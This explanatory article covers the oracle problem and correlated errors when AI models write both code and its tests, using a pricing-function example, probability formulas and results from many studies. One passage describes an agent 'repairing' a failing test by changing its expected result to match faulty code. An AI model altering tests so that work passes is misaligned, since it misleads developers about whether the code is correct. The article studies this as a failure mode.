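# Circularity and correlated errors when AI models write both code and tests

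## How a test judges a program

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking whether it does what its makers intended. Until recently, people wrote both the programs and most of the tests. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do both, often in one session. A developer describes a feature, and the model writes the code, writes tests for it, runs them and reports that they pass. If the model misinterprets the feature, it may repeat the mistake in both the code and the tests, which then pass even though the program does the wrong thing.

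At some companies, models already write most of the code that goes into the finished product. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Engineers there direct and review the work rather than type it. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* reports that Google's chief executive gave that figure in April 2026. Both companies sell coding models and are probably not typical. The same article describes a survey by the software company Sonar, in which respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 percent of their code in 2025. Nobody has measured the share for the industry as a whole.

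### The parts of a test

Suppose a shop wants a small function that computes what a customer pays, and asks for it in one line: orders of $100 or more get 10 percent off. That line is the specification, a statement, usually in ordinary language, of what a program should do. A correct program in the language Python might look like this:

```python
def price(total):
    if total >= 100:
        return total * 0.9
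    return total
```

A test for this program consists of an input and an expected result, which is the output the program must produce for the test to pass. One sensible test has the input 100 and the expected result 90. The computer runs the program on 100, and the test passes if the output is 90. A collection of such tests is a test suite, and developers usually say that the suite passes when every test in it does.

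The 90 has to come from somewhere, and testers call its source the oracle. ASTQB's *Glossary of Software Testing Terms v3* lists an existing system, other software, a user manual and a person's specialised knowledge as possible oracles, but adds that the oracle "should not be the code". This is because if a tester uses the program's own output as the expected result, the test will pass even if that output is wrong.

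Changing one character makes the second line read `total > 100`. This fault makes the program charge $100 instead of $90 for a $100 order, but the program is right for every other order.

Researchers who study such faults need to decide which is right when a program and a test disagree. They compare both the code and the test's expected results with a reference implementation, a program they trust to behave correctly. A working developer seldom has one. If the shop already had a correct pricing function, it would have little reason to ask a model to write another.

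### The oracle problem

Whoever writes "100 should give 90" is claiming both that 100 is an input worth trying and that 90 is the right answer.

A tool can choose good test inputs from the code alone. If it finds a comparison with 100, it can propose 99, 100 and 101 without knowing what the program is for, and a poorly chosen input only wastes a little time. But the code doesn't establish the correct output for each input. For example, `total > 100` doesn't show whether the shop wanted to give the discount on an order of exactly $100, so the tool would have to learn that from the shop.

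The oracle problem is the difficulty of telling whether a program's behaviour is correct for a given input. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), Barr, Harman and colleagues observed that nearly four decades of research had produced many significant advances in generating inputs automatically, but that none of them addressed how to check outputs. Where no formal specification exists, they wrote, the last source of information about correct behaviour is a human, who may know of undocumented, informal expectations and norms. Language models have made the problem more pressing. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) points out that people without expertise now rely on AI-generated code that they cannot reliably check.

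Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, gave the matter a precise form. Write *o(t, p)* for the statement that program *p* passes test *t* according to oracle *o*, and *corr(t, p, s)* for the statement that *p* really does behave correctly on *t*, given the true requirements *s*. Two properties of an oracle follow:

- It is sound if *o(t, p)* implies *corr(t, p, s)*: whatever passes is correct on that test.
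- It is complete if *corr(t, p, s)* implies *o(t, p)*: whatever is correct on that test passes.

An oracle that lacks soundness misses faults, while one that lacks completeness fails correct programs. Staats and his co-authors pointed out that only a sound oracle justifies testers' common claim that a program is at least correct on the tests they ran, and that sound oracles are rare in practice.

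Their *s* stands for what the software's users actually require, which a written specification may record badly. The shop might have written "orders over $100" while meaning to include $100 itself, and then a test based on the written words would check for the wrong price on an order of exactly $100. A misreading, an interpretation that differs from what was intended, can therefore come from careless reading or from poor wording in the specification.

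Models vary widely in how well they supply expected results. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) tested two small models against panels of programs that benchmarks had accepted as correct, counting only inputs on which the whole panel agreed. On two sets of tasks, the expected results from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B matched the panel 44 and 28 percent of the time, and those from the newer Qwen3.5-9B matched 59 and 50 percent of the time. The panel confirmed every test in only 2.5 to 11.5 percent of suites.

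Stronger models with clearer instructions do far better. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.5 write tests for three small services with carefully worded specifications. Only 0.7 to 2.3 percent of the tests wrongly failed the reference implementation, mostly because they checked for specific behaviour that the specification had left open. Three small services are limited evidence, but the results suggest that a capable model can get most expected results right when the request is precise. The main concerns are then imprecise requests and cases where the model gets both the code and the test wrong.

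### From request to "all tests pass"

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run programs. It typically handles the shop's one-line request in the following steps. At three of these steps, a single mistake can get into both the code and the tests.

The agent begins by interpreting the request. This is the earliest point at which one mistake can spread to both the program and the tests, because both follow from that interpretation. Suppose the agent reads "$100 or more" as "more than $100". It writes `total > 100`, and when it later works out what a $100 order should cost, it answers $100. Sion and April describe the general case, in which a program and a test suite based on the same misreading can agree with each other while both disagree with the specification.

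Next the agent writes the code. Even if it has understood the rule correctly, it can still make a mistake here, such as typing `>` instead of `>=`. At this point the mistake exists only in the code, and a good test would expose it.

Then the model writes the tests, usually in the same session. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) reproduced this arrangement experimentally in *On the risk of coding before testing*. A model receives a task, its faulty program stays in the conversation, and the user then asks the same model for tests. A language model generates text based on everything already in front of it, which now includes the faulty line. The model may therefore repeat its mistake by working out the expected result for 100 from its own code instead of the shop's rule, and arrive at 100.

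The agent runs the suite. This step is mechanical and adds no knowledge of what the shop wants; the computer only compares numbers.

If a test fails, the agent repairs the program or the test, and one mistake can spread for a third time. Suppose the test correctly expects 90 and the program returns 100. The agent can make the test pass by changing `>` to `>=` in the program or by changing 90 to 100 in the test. The failure message would be the same if the test were wrong instead, so the agent has to check the specification to know which change is right.

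Finally, the agent reports that all tests pass, and the developer sees green check marks next to tests that the model wrote for its own code. Unless someone opens the test file and asks what a $100 order should cost, the original request is still the only source of information about what the shop intended.

### Right and wrong code, right and wrong tests

With one program and one test, there are four combinations to consider. For the $100 order they come out as follows.

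| Code | Test | Program returns | Test expects | Developer sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (`>=`) | Right | 90 | 90 | Pass |
| Wrong (`>`) | Right | 100 | 90 | Fail |
| Right (`>=`) | Wrong | 90 | 100 | Fail |
| Wrong (`>`) | Wrong in the same way | 100 | 100 | Pass |

The two failures are hard to tell apart, since each is a mismatch between 90 and 100. But either failure prompts the developer or the agent to investigate, and they may then reread the request, notice "or more", and correct whichever side is wrong. A false alarm wastes time, but it does real damage only if the agent "repairs" a correct program.

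The top and bottom rows both produce a pass, which gives nobody a reason to look for an error. Rerunning the suite will not distinguish them, and neither will adding tests based on the same misreading. The agent could add checks for $100 orders in ten currencies, and they would all expect full price and pass. The difference shows up only when someone checks the result against a source outside the code and its tests, such as the shop's owner, a receipt from the old till or a reference implementation.

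The bottom row also depends on the two errors matching. Suppose the person or model writing the test had confused the discount with another promotion and expected 80. The faulty program would still return 100, so the test would fail and somebody would investigate, even though both the code and the test were wrong. A bad test is therefore more dangerous when it shares the code's error, and how far a developer should trust a pass depends on how often the errors match.

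### Why a faulty program passes

The matching error is one of several ways for the faulty pricing function to get through, and they call for different remedies.

The suite may contain no input on which the faulty program gives a different output from a correct one. For example, a suite might have two tests, one expecting 50 for an input of 50 and the other expecting 180 for an input of 200. Both expected results are right, and the faulty program passes both tests. Together the tests run every line of the function and take both branches of the comparison, so a tool that measures coverage (the share of the code that the tests execute) would report 100 percent. Lecture notes from George Mason University list four conditions for noticing a failure: the test must reach the fault, the fault must put the program into an incorrect state, that state must carry through to the output, and the tester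 must observe the part that is wrong. The inputs 50 and 200 reach the faulty comparison, but it gives the right answer for both.

Good programmers and good models leave such gaps too. In Sion and April's study, the agent correctly tied each payment's retry key, a label that prevents double charging, to the user rather than the login session, but it wrote no test for that rule. The experimenters deliberately broke the rule in a copy of their reference implementation, and all the agent's tests still passed when run on it. More inputs, or better chosen ones, would close this kind of gap.

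They would not help where a test does exercise the fault but expects the wrong result, as when the suite contains "100 should give 100". Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, measured the two things separately. They call a fault *f* triggered by a test *t* when the faulty program's output differs from that of the correct program *p*, and detected when, in addition, the test's oracle flags the output:

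*triggered(f, t)* ⇔ *output(f, t)* ≠ *output(p, t)*

*detected(f, t)* ⇔ *triggered(f, t)* and *output(f, t)* ≠ *oracle(t)*

The researchers collected 6,066 faulty programs that five models had written for standard programming exercises, then assembled high-coverage suites by sampling model-written tests. On average, the suites triggered between 32 and 39 percent of the faults, depending on the kind of coverage, but detected only about 1 to 2 percent. Both figures are low partly because the researchers discarded the easy faults and kept only the hardest one for each task. The gap between the figures is more informative. Most triggered faults went undetected, mainly because the test's expected result was wrong. Coverage does not reveal this problem. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) notes that a test with wrong expectations passes on the faulty code and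 covers it, so an evaluation based on passing and coverage counts it as a good test.

The suite may also have once contained the correct test and lost it. Suppose the agent wrote "100 should give 90", the test correctly failed, and the agent changed the 90 to 100. The finished file is then identical to one in which the expected result was wrong from the start, and only the edit history would show the difference. This difference matters for the remedy, because a rule that forbids the agent to alter tests would have preserved the correct test but would not help with one that was wrong when written.

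## What a passing suite says when errors are correlated

Since a faulty program can pass its tests in several ways, a developer needs to know how often a program that passes is wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the answer from three numbers:

- the prior fault rate *q*, the share of programs that are wrong before anyone tests them;
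- the miss rate *m*, the share of wrong programs that their suites pass;
- the false-alarm rate *a*, the share of correct programs that their suites fail.

Suppose a model writes programs for 1,000 tasks, with a suite for each, and 200 of the programs are wrong. The suites fail 5 percent of the 800 correct programs, which leaves 760 that pass. With a miss rate of 30 percent, 60 of the wrong programs pass as well. So 820 programs pass, and 60 of them, or 7.3 percent, are wrong. In general:

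*P(wrong | pass)* = *qm* / (*qm* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*))

Higher miss rates change the picture quickly.

| Miss rate | Wrong programs that pass | All programs that pass | Share of passing programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60 | 820 | 7.3% |
| 48% | 96 | 856 | 11.2% |
| 86% | 172 | 932 | 18.5% |

At a miss rate of 86 percent, the developer learns almost nothing from a passing suite, since 20 percent of the programs were wrong to begin with. Experimenters have measured detection rates of 14 and 25 percent for model-written tests, which are miss rates of 86 and 75 percent. Even a failing suite means little at 86 percent, because the failures include 40 correct programs and only 28 wrong ones.

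A pass lowers the probability of a fault only if wrong programs pass less often than correct ones, that is, if *m* is smaller than 1 − *a*. *CVeDRL* (2026), which proposes a way to train models that check code, derives a similar threshold for a single test whose expected result may be wrong.

The prior fault rate matters just as much. If only 20 of the 1,000 programs were wrong, then even with a miss rate of 86 percent, just 1.8 percent of the passing programs would be wrong. That figure is low almost entirely because the code was good to begin with, since only 2 percent of the programs were wrong before any testing.

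Nobody knows *q* and *m* for an ordinary project, but researchers can estimate the last column of the table directly by running stricter tests on programs that have already passed. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) submitted model-written solutions to the practice site LeetCode. The solutions had all passed the tests of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming exercises for comparing models. LeetCode's tests found errors in 20 percent of the solutions to medium problems and 40 percent of those to hard ones. LiveCodeBench takes its expected results from reference solutions, so its tests probably missed these errors because they lacked the necessary inputs, not because their expected results were wrong.

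### The miss rate that counts

The *m* in the formula is the miss rate on the faults that this model's code actually has. Instead of measuring this, developers and researchers often use mutation testing, in which a tool makes small changes to a program, called mutants, and counts how many the suite catches.

Suppose the shop's faulty function, which uses `total > 100`, has a suite that expects 50 for 50, 100 for 100 and 180 for 200. Every test passes. When a mutation testing tool replaces `>` with `<`, the suite catches the change because a $50 order now costs $45. It also catches a change from 0.9 to 0.8. When the tool replaces `>` with `>=`, a $100 order costs $90, so the test expecting 100 fails and the tool records a third success. But this last mutant is the correct program, so the suite has caught all three changes and still missed the code's only fault.

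In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) studied about 100,000 tests that 11 models wrote for 318 Java methods with real, documented bugs. When the models worked from the corrected code, coverage and mutation scores were somewhat useful for comparing different models' tests. When the code might already be faulty, coverage became unreliable, and the researchers ruled out mutation scores. Mutation testing starts from a suite that passes on the existing code, so it excludes the tests that expose the code's fault.

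A test suite's average detection rate on faults written by others can also be too pessimistic. Ma and colleagues found that suites built mainly from model-generated material missed human-written bugs far more often than model-written ones. The models' errors fell into a few patterns and were less varied than the human errors.

*BACE* (2026), a method that improves a set of programs and a set of tests together, gives a wrong program a probability β of passing a valid test and γ of passing a broken one. If a share *v* of the tests is valid, the miss rate of one test is *v*β + (1 − *v*)γ. Better test inputs reduce β. When the errors in code and tests are unrelated, γ is usually small, because a wrong program's output seldom matches a wrong expected result, but it rises towards 1 when the code and tests share a misreading.

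### When hard tasks defeat both code and tests

Errors can coincide even if the test writer has never seen the code and has no tendency to repeat its mistakes. The mathematics comes from aerospace, where engineers in the 1980s hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and a computer take the majority result. If two programs each failed on one input in a thousand, and failed independently, both would fail on only one input in a million.

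Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why that multiplication is usually wrong. They imagined the whole population of programmers who might write the program, and let θ(*x*) be the share of them whose version would fail on input *x*. If two teams work without any contact, both versions fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives:

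*P(both fail)* = *E*[θ²] = (*E*[θ])² + *Var*(θ)

Here *E* is the average and *Var* is the variance, which measures how much difficulty differs from input to input. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee compared this to tossing two similar coins that each land tails 40 percent of the time under one condition and 60 percent under another. If both coins are tossed under the same condition, and the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall. But the probability that both land tails is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 that independence would give.

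Even when teams don't influence each other, their programs can tend to fail on the same inputs. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains that seeing one version fail suggests that the input was difficult, which makes the other version more likely to fail too. For a distribution of difficulty that they thought plausible, Eckhardt and Lee calculated that reaching a failure probability below one in a billion would take seventeen versions, rather than the five predicted if failures were independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found coincident failures among 27 human-written programs in 1986, and *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports them among programs written by AI agents.

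Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, adapted the model to a builder and a verifier. For a program and its tests, let *c(x)* be the probability that the code for task *x* is wrong. Let *t(x)* be the probability that the suite is blind, meaning that it would miss the kind of fault that programs for this task tend to have, whether or not the program at hand has it. If the two errors are independent on each single task, then over all tasks:

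*P(code wrong and tests blind)* = *E*[*c*]*E*[*t*] + *Cov*(*c*, *t*)

The covariance, *Cov*, is positive when the tasks that produce wrong code also tend to produce blind tests. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard:

| Tasks | Code wrong | Tests blind | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Hard half | 38% | 50% | 19% |
| Average | 20% | 30% | 9.6% |

The share of programs that are wrong but pass is 9.6 percent, of which 6 points come from multiplying the two averages and 3.6 from the covariance. Of 1,000 programs, 200 are wrong and 96 of those pass, so the miss rate is 48 percent, as in the middle row of the earlier table. The 500 easy tasks yield 10 wrong programs, of which one passes, and the 500 hard tasks yield 190, of which 95 pass. The average miss rate across tasks is only 30 percent because it gives easy and hard tasks equal weight, even though nearly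 all the wrong programs come from the hard ones.

Statisticians often express such a link between two yes-or-no events as the phi coefficient, φ. It is 0 when the events are independent and 1 when each occurs exactly when the other does:

φ = (*P(A and B)* − *P(A)P(B)*) / √(*P(A)*(1 − *P(A)*) *P(B)*(1 − *P(B)*))

In the example φ is 0.036 / √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.20. Most researchers would call that a weak correlation, but it raises the miss rate from 30 to 48 percent. The same φ raises the miss rate more when faults are rare. If only 2 percent of programs were wrong and 30 percent of suites were blind, a φ of 0.20 would mean that the tests missed more than 90 percent of the faults. When a model usually writes correct code, a low φ therefore does not rule out a high miss rate.

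The 48 percent in this example does not depend on who wrote the tests. Two different models, or two people, would produce the same figure if they found the same tasks hard.

### Blindness to one's own errors

Ghanem argues that a model testing its own code is unlikely to flag the flaws it tends to produce, because it rates them as unlikely to be wrong. If so, writing a flaw and missing it are correlated even within a single task, and multiplying *c(x)* by *t(x)* no longer gives the probability that both happen.

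Suppose the model's suites for hard tasks still miss half of the faults that other programmers make, but miss 90 percent of the model's own. Then 171 of the 190 wrong programs on hard tasks pass, along with the one from the easy tasks. The total is 172 of 200, the 86 percent in the bottom row of the first table. Of all 1,000 programs, 17.2 percent are now wrong but pass. Chance accounts for 6 percentage points of this, shared difficulty for 3.6, and the suites' higher miss rate on the model's own faults for 7.6.

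Having a different model write the tests might remove the 7.6 points, but it would not reduce the 3.6 points if that model struggles with the same tasks.

Shared difficulty also complicates measurement. Ghanem proposes dividing a verifier's miss rate on the builder's own flaws by its miss rate on independently seeded flaws, and reading any ratio above 1 as correlated failure. In the example with shared difficulty alone, seeded faults spread evenly over the tasks would give a ratio of 48 / 30, or 1.6, even though the model has no special trouble with its own errors. A ratio above 1 therefore shows correlation but doesn't identify its cause. To isolate a model's blindness to its own errors, an experimenter has to compare the miss rate on its own faults with the miss rate on other people's faults in the same tasks. That ratio would be 1 if the model had no such blindness, and in the last example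 it is 90 / 50, or 1.8, on the hard tasks.

Comparisons between two programs have the same problem. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many failures two programs should share by chance. If each fails 10 of 100 tests, for example, they should share one failure. This calculation assumes that all the tests are equally hard, which they are not. The researchers therefore analysed ordinary inputs and edge cases separately, which reduces the problem, but tests within each group still differ in difficulty.

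### Tests with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee's variance can't be negative, because both of their programs come from the same population and find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered versions that teams develop by deliberately different methods. Each method, A and B, then has its own difficulty function, and the variance becomes a covariance:

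*P(both fail)* = *E*[θ_A]*E*[θ_B] + *Cov*(θ_A, θ_B)

The formula for code and tests already has this shape, since writing a program and testing it are different activities. Its covariance can be zero or negative. If the suites in the example missed 30 percent of faults on easy and hard tasks alike, 60 wrong programs would pass. If they missed 50 percent on the easy tasks and 10 percent on the hard ones, only 24 would pass, for a miss rate of 12 percent. The suites would be no better on average, but they would catch more faults on the hard tasks, where the code is wrong more often.

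Some evidence suggests that ways of finding faults can complement each other like this. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) uses data from an experiment in which university students looked for eight seeded faults in each of two railway signalling programs. Twenty-seven students checked the code without running it, and 36 tested the running program. In the second program, 15 percent of the checkers and 94 percent of the testers missed one fault, while 81 percent of the checkers and 28 percent of the testers missed another. Overall, the covariance between the two groups' miss rates was −0.038. The researchers calculated that a checker and a tester together would miss 17.9 percent of the faults, compared with 21.7 percent if their misses were independent.

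In the first program the covariance was slightly positive, at +0.004. The mixed pair still did better, missing 19.9 percent of faults against 23.5 percent for two checkers. Sixteen faults are too few to establish how common negative covariance is. In 2001, Littlewood and colleagues thought that negative covariance might be "little more than an interesting mathematical curiosity" for separately written programs, since no developer could justify assuming it in a real project. They also warned that these formulas describe averages and do not show how reliable any particular system is.

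Zero covariance may be a more realistic aim for model-written code. For example, a receipt from the shop's old till shows what a $100 order cost, and the model can read it just as easily even if it finds the pricing rule confusing.

### Why more tests reach a ceiling

Having the model write a second suite to catch what the first missed is likely to help less than it would if the two suites' errors were independent. Littlewood and colleagues proved that repeating the same fault-finding procedure always falls short in this way unless every fault is equally hard to find, because the faults that survive the first attempt are mostly the hard ones.

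In the example with shared difficulty, one suite lets 96 wrong programs through. Suppose the model then writes a second, separate suite for every task, with the same chances of being blind. About 48 wrong programs would pass both. A developer who knew only the average chance of 30 percent and squared it would have expected 18.

More suites would keep reducing the number of wrong programs that pass, because each suite has a new 50 percent chance of catching a fault in a hard task. But more tests cannot expose a misreading that they share with the code. If 40 of the 200 wrong programs are based on such misreadings, they will always pass, and the miss rate cannot fall below 20 percent.

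Ma and colleagues describe the ceiling with a formula from survey statistics. If each test has probability *p* of detecting a fault, and the detections have an average correlation ρ, then *n* tests are worth only about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. However large *n* becomes, this never exceeds 1/ρ, and the detection rate approaches:

1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/ρ)

With *p* at 30 percent and ρ at 0.2, ten tests detect about 72 percent of faults, a hundred detect 82 percent, and no number detects more than about 83 percent. Ten independent tests would detect 97 percent. The formula is an approximation, and Eckhardt and Lee had already doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture how failures overlap. But Ma and his co-authors observed the levelling-off in practice. They collected 1,840 programming-contest problems with an average of 37 wrong human submissions each, and tested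 the submissions on growing numbers of random inputs. The detection rate flattened out below 100 percent, even though every expected result came from a correct solution.

The number of tests a model writes is also a poor guide to how well its suite catches bugs. Zhao and colleagues found only a weak correlation across models between the size of a suite and its detection of real bugs.

Adding tests also makes a suite more likely to fail a correct program, because any test may have the wrong expected result. If one test in a hundred has such an error, the errors are independent, and each one makes a correct program fail, a suite of fifty tests will fail about 40 percent of correct programs.

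## Code and tests built on the same misreading

A program and its tests can share a misreading even if the model never looks at the program while writing the tests. This happens when the specification leaves a question open and the model answers it the same way both times.

Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, used a request of this kind. A function receives a piece of text such as "3-6" and must return every whole number in that range, including both ends. For a single number such as "7", it must return a list containing only that number. One model's program was essentially this:

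```python
def parse_range(s):
    if "-" in s:
        parts = s.split("-")
        start, end = int(parts[0]), int(parts[1])
        return list(range(start, end + 1))
    return [int(s)]
```

The program handles "3-6" and "7" correctly. For "5-1" it counts up from 5 and returns an empty list because 1 is less than 5. For "1-2-3" it ignores the 3 and returns 1 and 2. The request doesn't cover either input, but the researchers' rules for the task required the program to report an error in both cases.

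Suppose a developer opens a new session with the same model, pastes in the request and asks for tests. The faulty program will still pass if the model writes no test for "5-1", or if it treats a backwards range as empty and writes a test that expects an empty list.

### Omission, ambiguity and plain error

In an omission, the model never thinks of a case, so neither its code nor its tests allow for it. Models leave cases out of their tests even when the specification covers them. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) gave coding agents detailed specifications of 165 command-line programs, typically more than 5,000 words each, and asked for complete test suites. It then counted how many seeded faults the suites caught, where each fault broke a single requirement. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, caught only 55.5 percent of the faults, although 96 percent of its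 tests were valid, meaning that they passed on the reference implementation. One program's search command had to accept several files, and a seeded fault made it ignore the second. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with only one file, so its tests missed the fault.

When the researchers also gave GPT-5.6 Sol the reference implementation to run, its detection rate rose only from 37.7 to 38.1 percent. The model could now get the right answer for any input, but it still didn't try the inputs that would have exposed the errors. Unclear wording was therefore not the main reason it missed them.

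Different models also leave out many of the same cases. Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash all missed the same 41 percent of the faults. Given their separate miss rates, all three would have missed only about 18 percent if their misses had been independent. Some of this overlap is probably because some faults are harder for all of them to catch. Code may also handle an untested case correctly. The programs that Opus 5 wrote from the same specifications passed 92 percent of the reference tests.

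When a request is ambiguous, even a thorough tester may try the right input and still miss the fault. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicate occurrences from a list. Given 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, one program keeps the first copy of each number and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Another drops every number that appears more than once and returns 1, 3, 5. Both readings are defensible. If the code and the test's expected result follow the same reading, the test passes even if the user meant the other.

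In a plain error, the specification is clear but the model gets it wrong in both the code and the tests, for instance by using a faulty method to find the smallest circle around a set of points. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asks for the shortest palindrome, a text that reads the same in both directions, beginning with given letters. For ABC the answer is ABCBA. After the researchers deleted that example from the task, a model added all the letters again in reverse, giving ABCCBA. The paper attributes this to ambiguity, but the task still asked for the shortest palindrome. A model that uses the same rule to work out its expected results will write a test that requires ABCCBA.

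Clear wording doesn't reliably prevent such errors. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* describes a pilot study in which five models produced expected results from plain-language requirements for ten real bugs, without seeing the source code. ChatGPT rated a rule about whitespace as the least ambiguous of the ten, yet the models scored between 0.40 and 0.85 out of 1 on it. All five scored 1 on a time-zone rule that ChatGPT gave the highest ambiguity rating in the set. The researchers found no sign of a link between ambiguity and accuracy, though ten bugs are too few to rule one out.

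A model that gets a problem wrong in one form may get it right in another. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-5.3-Codex wrote formal specifications, which are exact logical statements of what a program should do. The researchers checked its code on 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification, and the code was correct for 153 of them. The model had evidently understood most of these problems but failed to specify them formally. A model can likewise make a mistake in a test that it does not make in the code.

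### The same default in separate sessions

A model can misread a task the same way each time it starts afresh. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) had three models write ten separate programs for each of several hundred short Python exercises. In roughly one exercise in ten, all ten programs behaved identically on the test inputs and all were wrong. One exercise asks for the largest value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the exercise's author wanted the largest integer. For a list containing 3, 7.5 and a word, the program would return 7.5, while the author's test would expect 3.

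The researchers then used versions of the exercises with deliberately defective wording. The share of exercises with ten identical wrong programs rose to between 23 and 55 percent, depending on the model and the defect. For GPT-4.1-mini it was 23 percent when the wording was ambiguous, 32 percent when it left out a requirement and 50 percent when it contradicted itself. A program counted as wrong if it differed from what the exercise's original author intended, which often no reader could have known from the defective text. The result matters for testing because ten separate attempts produced the same guess.

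Richter and Papadakis compared programs with other programs, so they did not measure how often a model makes the same guess in tests as in code. But a model's default guess when writing code probably persists when it writes expected results. Haeri and Ghelichi observed such a default in tests. In three separate attempts, they asked for tests of a function that converts a positive whole number into a spreadsheet column name. Each time, the model tested 0, which the request doesn't cover, and assumed that the function should report an error. The reference implementation returns an empty string instead.

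Ambiguous wording can also make a model less consistent. Yang and colleagues compared pairs of programs that GPT-4 had written for the same request. The share of pairs that differed on at least one test rose from 14 to 28 percent when the researchers made the wording ambiguous. Such differences are useful because they can make a test fail and reveal the ambiguity. A shared misreading is more likely to go undetected when the model strongly favors one interpretation.

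Many test suites don't test the point that the requirements leave undecided. Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, built 40 small tasks that each leave one point undecided, with two reference programs that resolve it differently. One task asks for the volume of a sphere and doesn't mention negative radii. Given a radius of −2, one program reports an error and the other returns −33.51. Three models wrote 600 test suites from the requirements, and 42.7 percent of the suites had no test that passed on one program and failed on the other. Passing such a suite doesn't show which reading the code follows. The other suites did distinguish the two programs, but a developer would notice the undecided point only if the code followed a different reading from the tests.

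### Asking instead of guessing

A model could avoid the problem by asking the user, but models do this less often than they should. Fang and colleagues deleted one to three details from each of 419 programming tasks and told the models to ask whenever a requirement seemed ambiguous. Recovering the missing details would have taken about 1.6 questions per task on average. GPT-5 asked 0.7, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked fewer than 0.3. GPT-5 solved 41 percent of the tasks this way, compared with 52.5 percent when given the full text. Letting Claude Sonnet 4.5 reason at length before answering did not make it ask more.

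When Yang and colleagues asked models directly whether requests were ambiguous, about half of the requests the models flagged were clear. The models in the study date from 2023 to January 2025, and newer ones may judge better.

Some systems look for disagreement between programs instead. ClarifyGPT, a method published in 2024, has a model write several programs for a request and asks the user a question only if the programs behave differently. Richter and Papadakis simulated this method with GPT-4.1-mini on the ambiguous exercises. The questions raised the share of correct programs from 36 to 51 percent, but the model had reached 76 percent with the original wording. In 23 percent of the exercises, all the programs were based on the same misreading, so the method returned a wrong program without asking anything. When it did ask, the question concerned a point on which the programs differed,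 which could be a minor edge case even when all of them were based on a misreading of the main task.

Mitsui's results suggest that it is better to look for open questions in the requirement itself than in a review that includes the code and tests. When a model reviewed the requirement together with the finished code and tests, it named the undecided point in only 4 of 30 reviews. When it examined the requirement for open points, it named that point in all 30. But it listed a median of seven points, and only 17 percent of all the points listed concerned the one that the task had deliberately left open. Someone still has to decide which points matter, which is why some of the verifiers described later report open questions rather than settle them.

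Answering every such question would be tedious, and the default is often what the user wanted. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied tasks such as explaining code and giving travel advice in *What Prompts Don't Say*, and found that models reliably met 41 percent of the requirements that the prompt left out. But after a model update, large drops in performance were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones, so a developer who relies on a default may get a different one from the next version.

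### Giving the test writer the rules

Haeri and Ghelichi tested what happens when the test writer no longer has to guess. A model wrote a program from a short request, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote tests without seeing the program, and a repair step used the test failures to correct the code. The researchers then checked the final program against a hidden, hand-written test suite. The main comparison changed only the instructions to the test writer and kept the same test writer, number of tests and repair procedure, except that the researchers sometimes allowed the version without rules a second repair round.

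In one version, Sonnet received the request and a full list of rules, and wrote one test per rule. The range parser had five:

- "a-b" gives all the numbers from a to b in ascending order;
- a single number gives a list containing that number;
- a range with a greater than b is an error;
- malformed text is an error;
- empty text is an error.

In the other version, Sonnet received only the request and an instruction to include invalid inputs, error conditions and boundary values. The researchers also tried several variations. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 wrote 48 programs for the eight main tasks, and 30 of them were faulty.

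| What the test writer received or did | Faulty programs caught, of 30 |
|---|---|
| Request only | 0 |
| Request only, with twice as many tests | 3 |
| Request only, listing the expected behaviours first | 2 |
| Request and instruction to test edge cases | 18 |
| Request only, checking general properties on random inputs | 28 |
| Request and rules as a plain paragraph | 27 |
| Request and rules as a list, one test per rule | 30 |

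The content of the rules mattered far more than their format. The rules helped almost as much in a paragraph as in a list, while planning the tests without them barely helped. Tests written with the rules also led to better repairs. When the model was told only to test edge cases, the repair step fully corrected 11 of the 18 faulty programs that the tests caught. With the rules, it corrected all 30.

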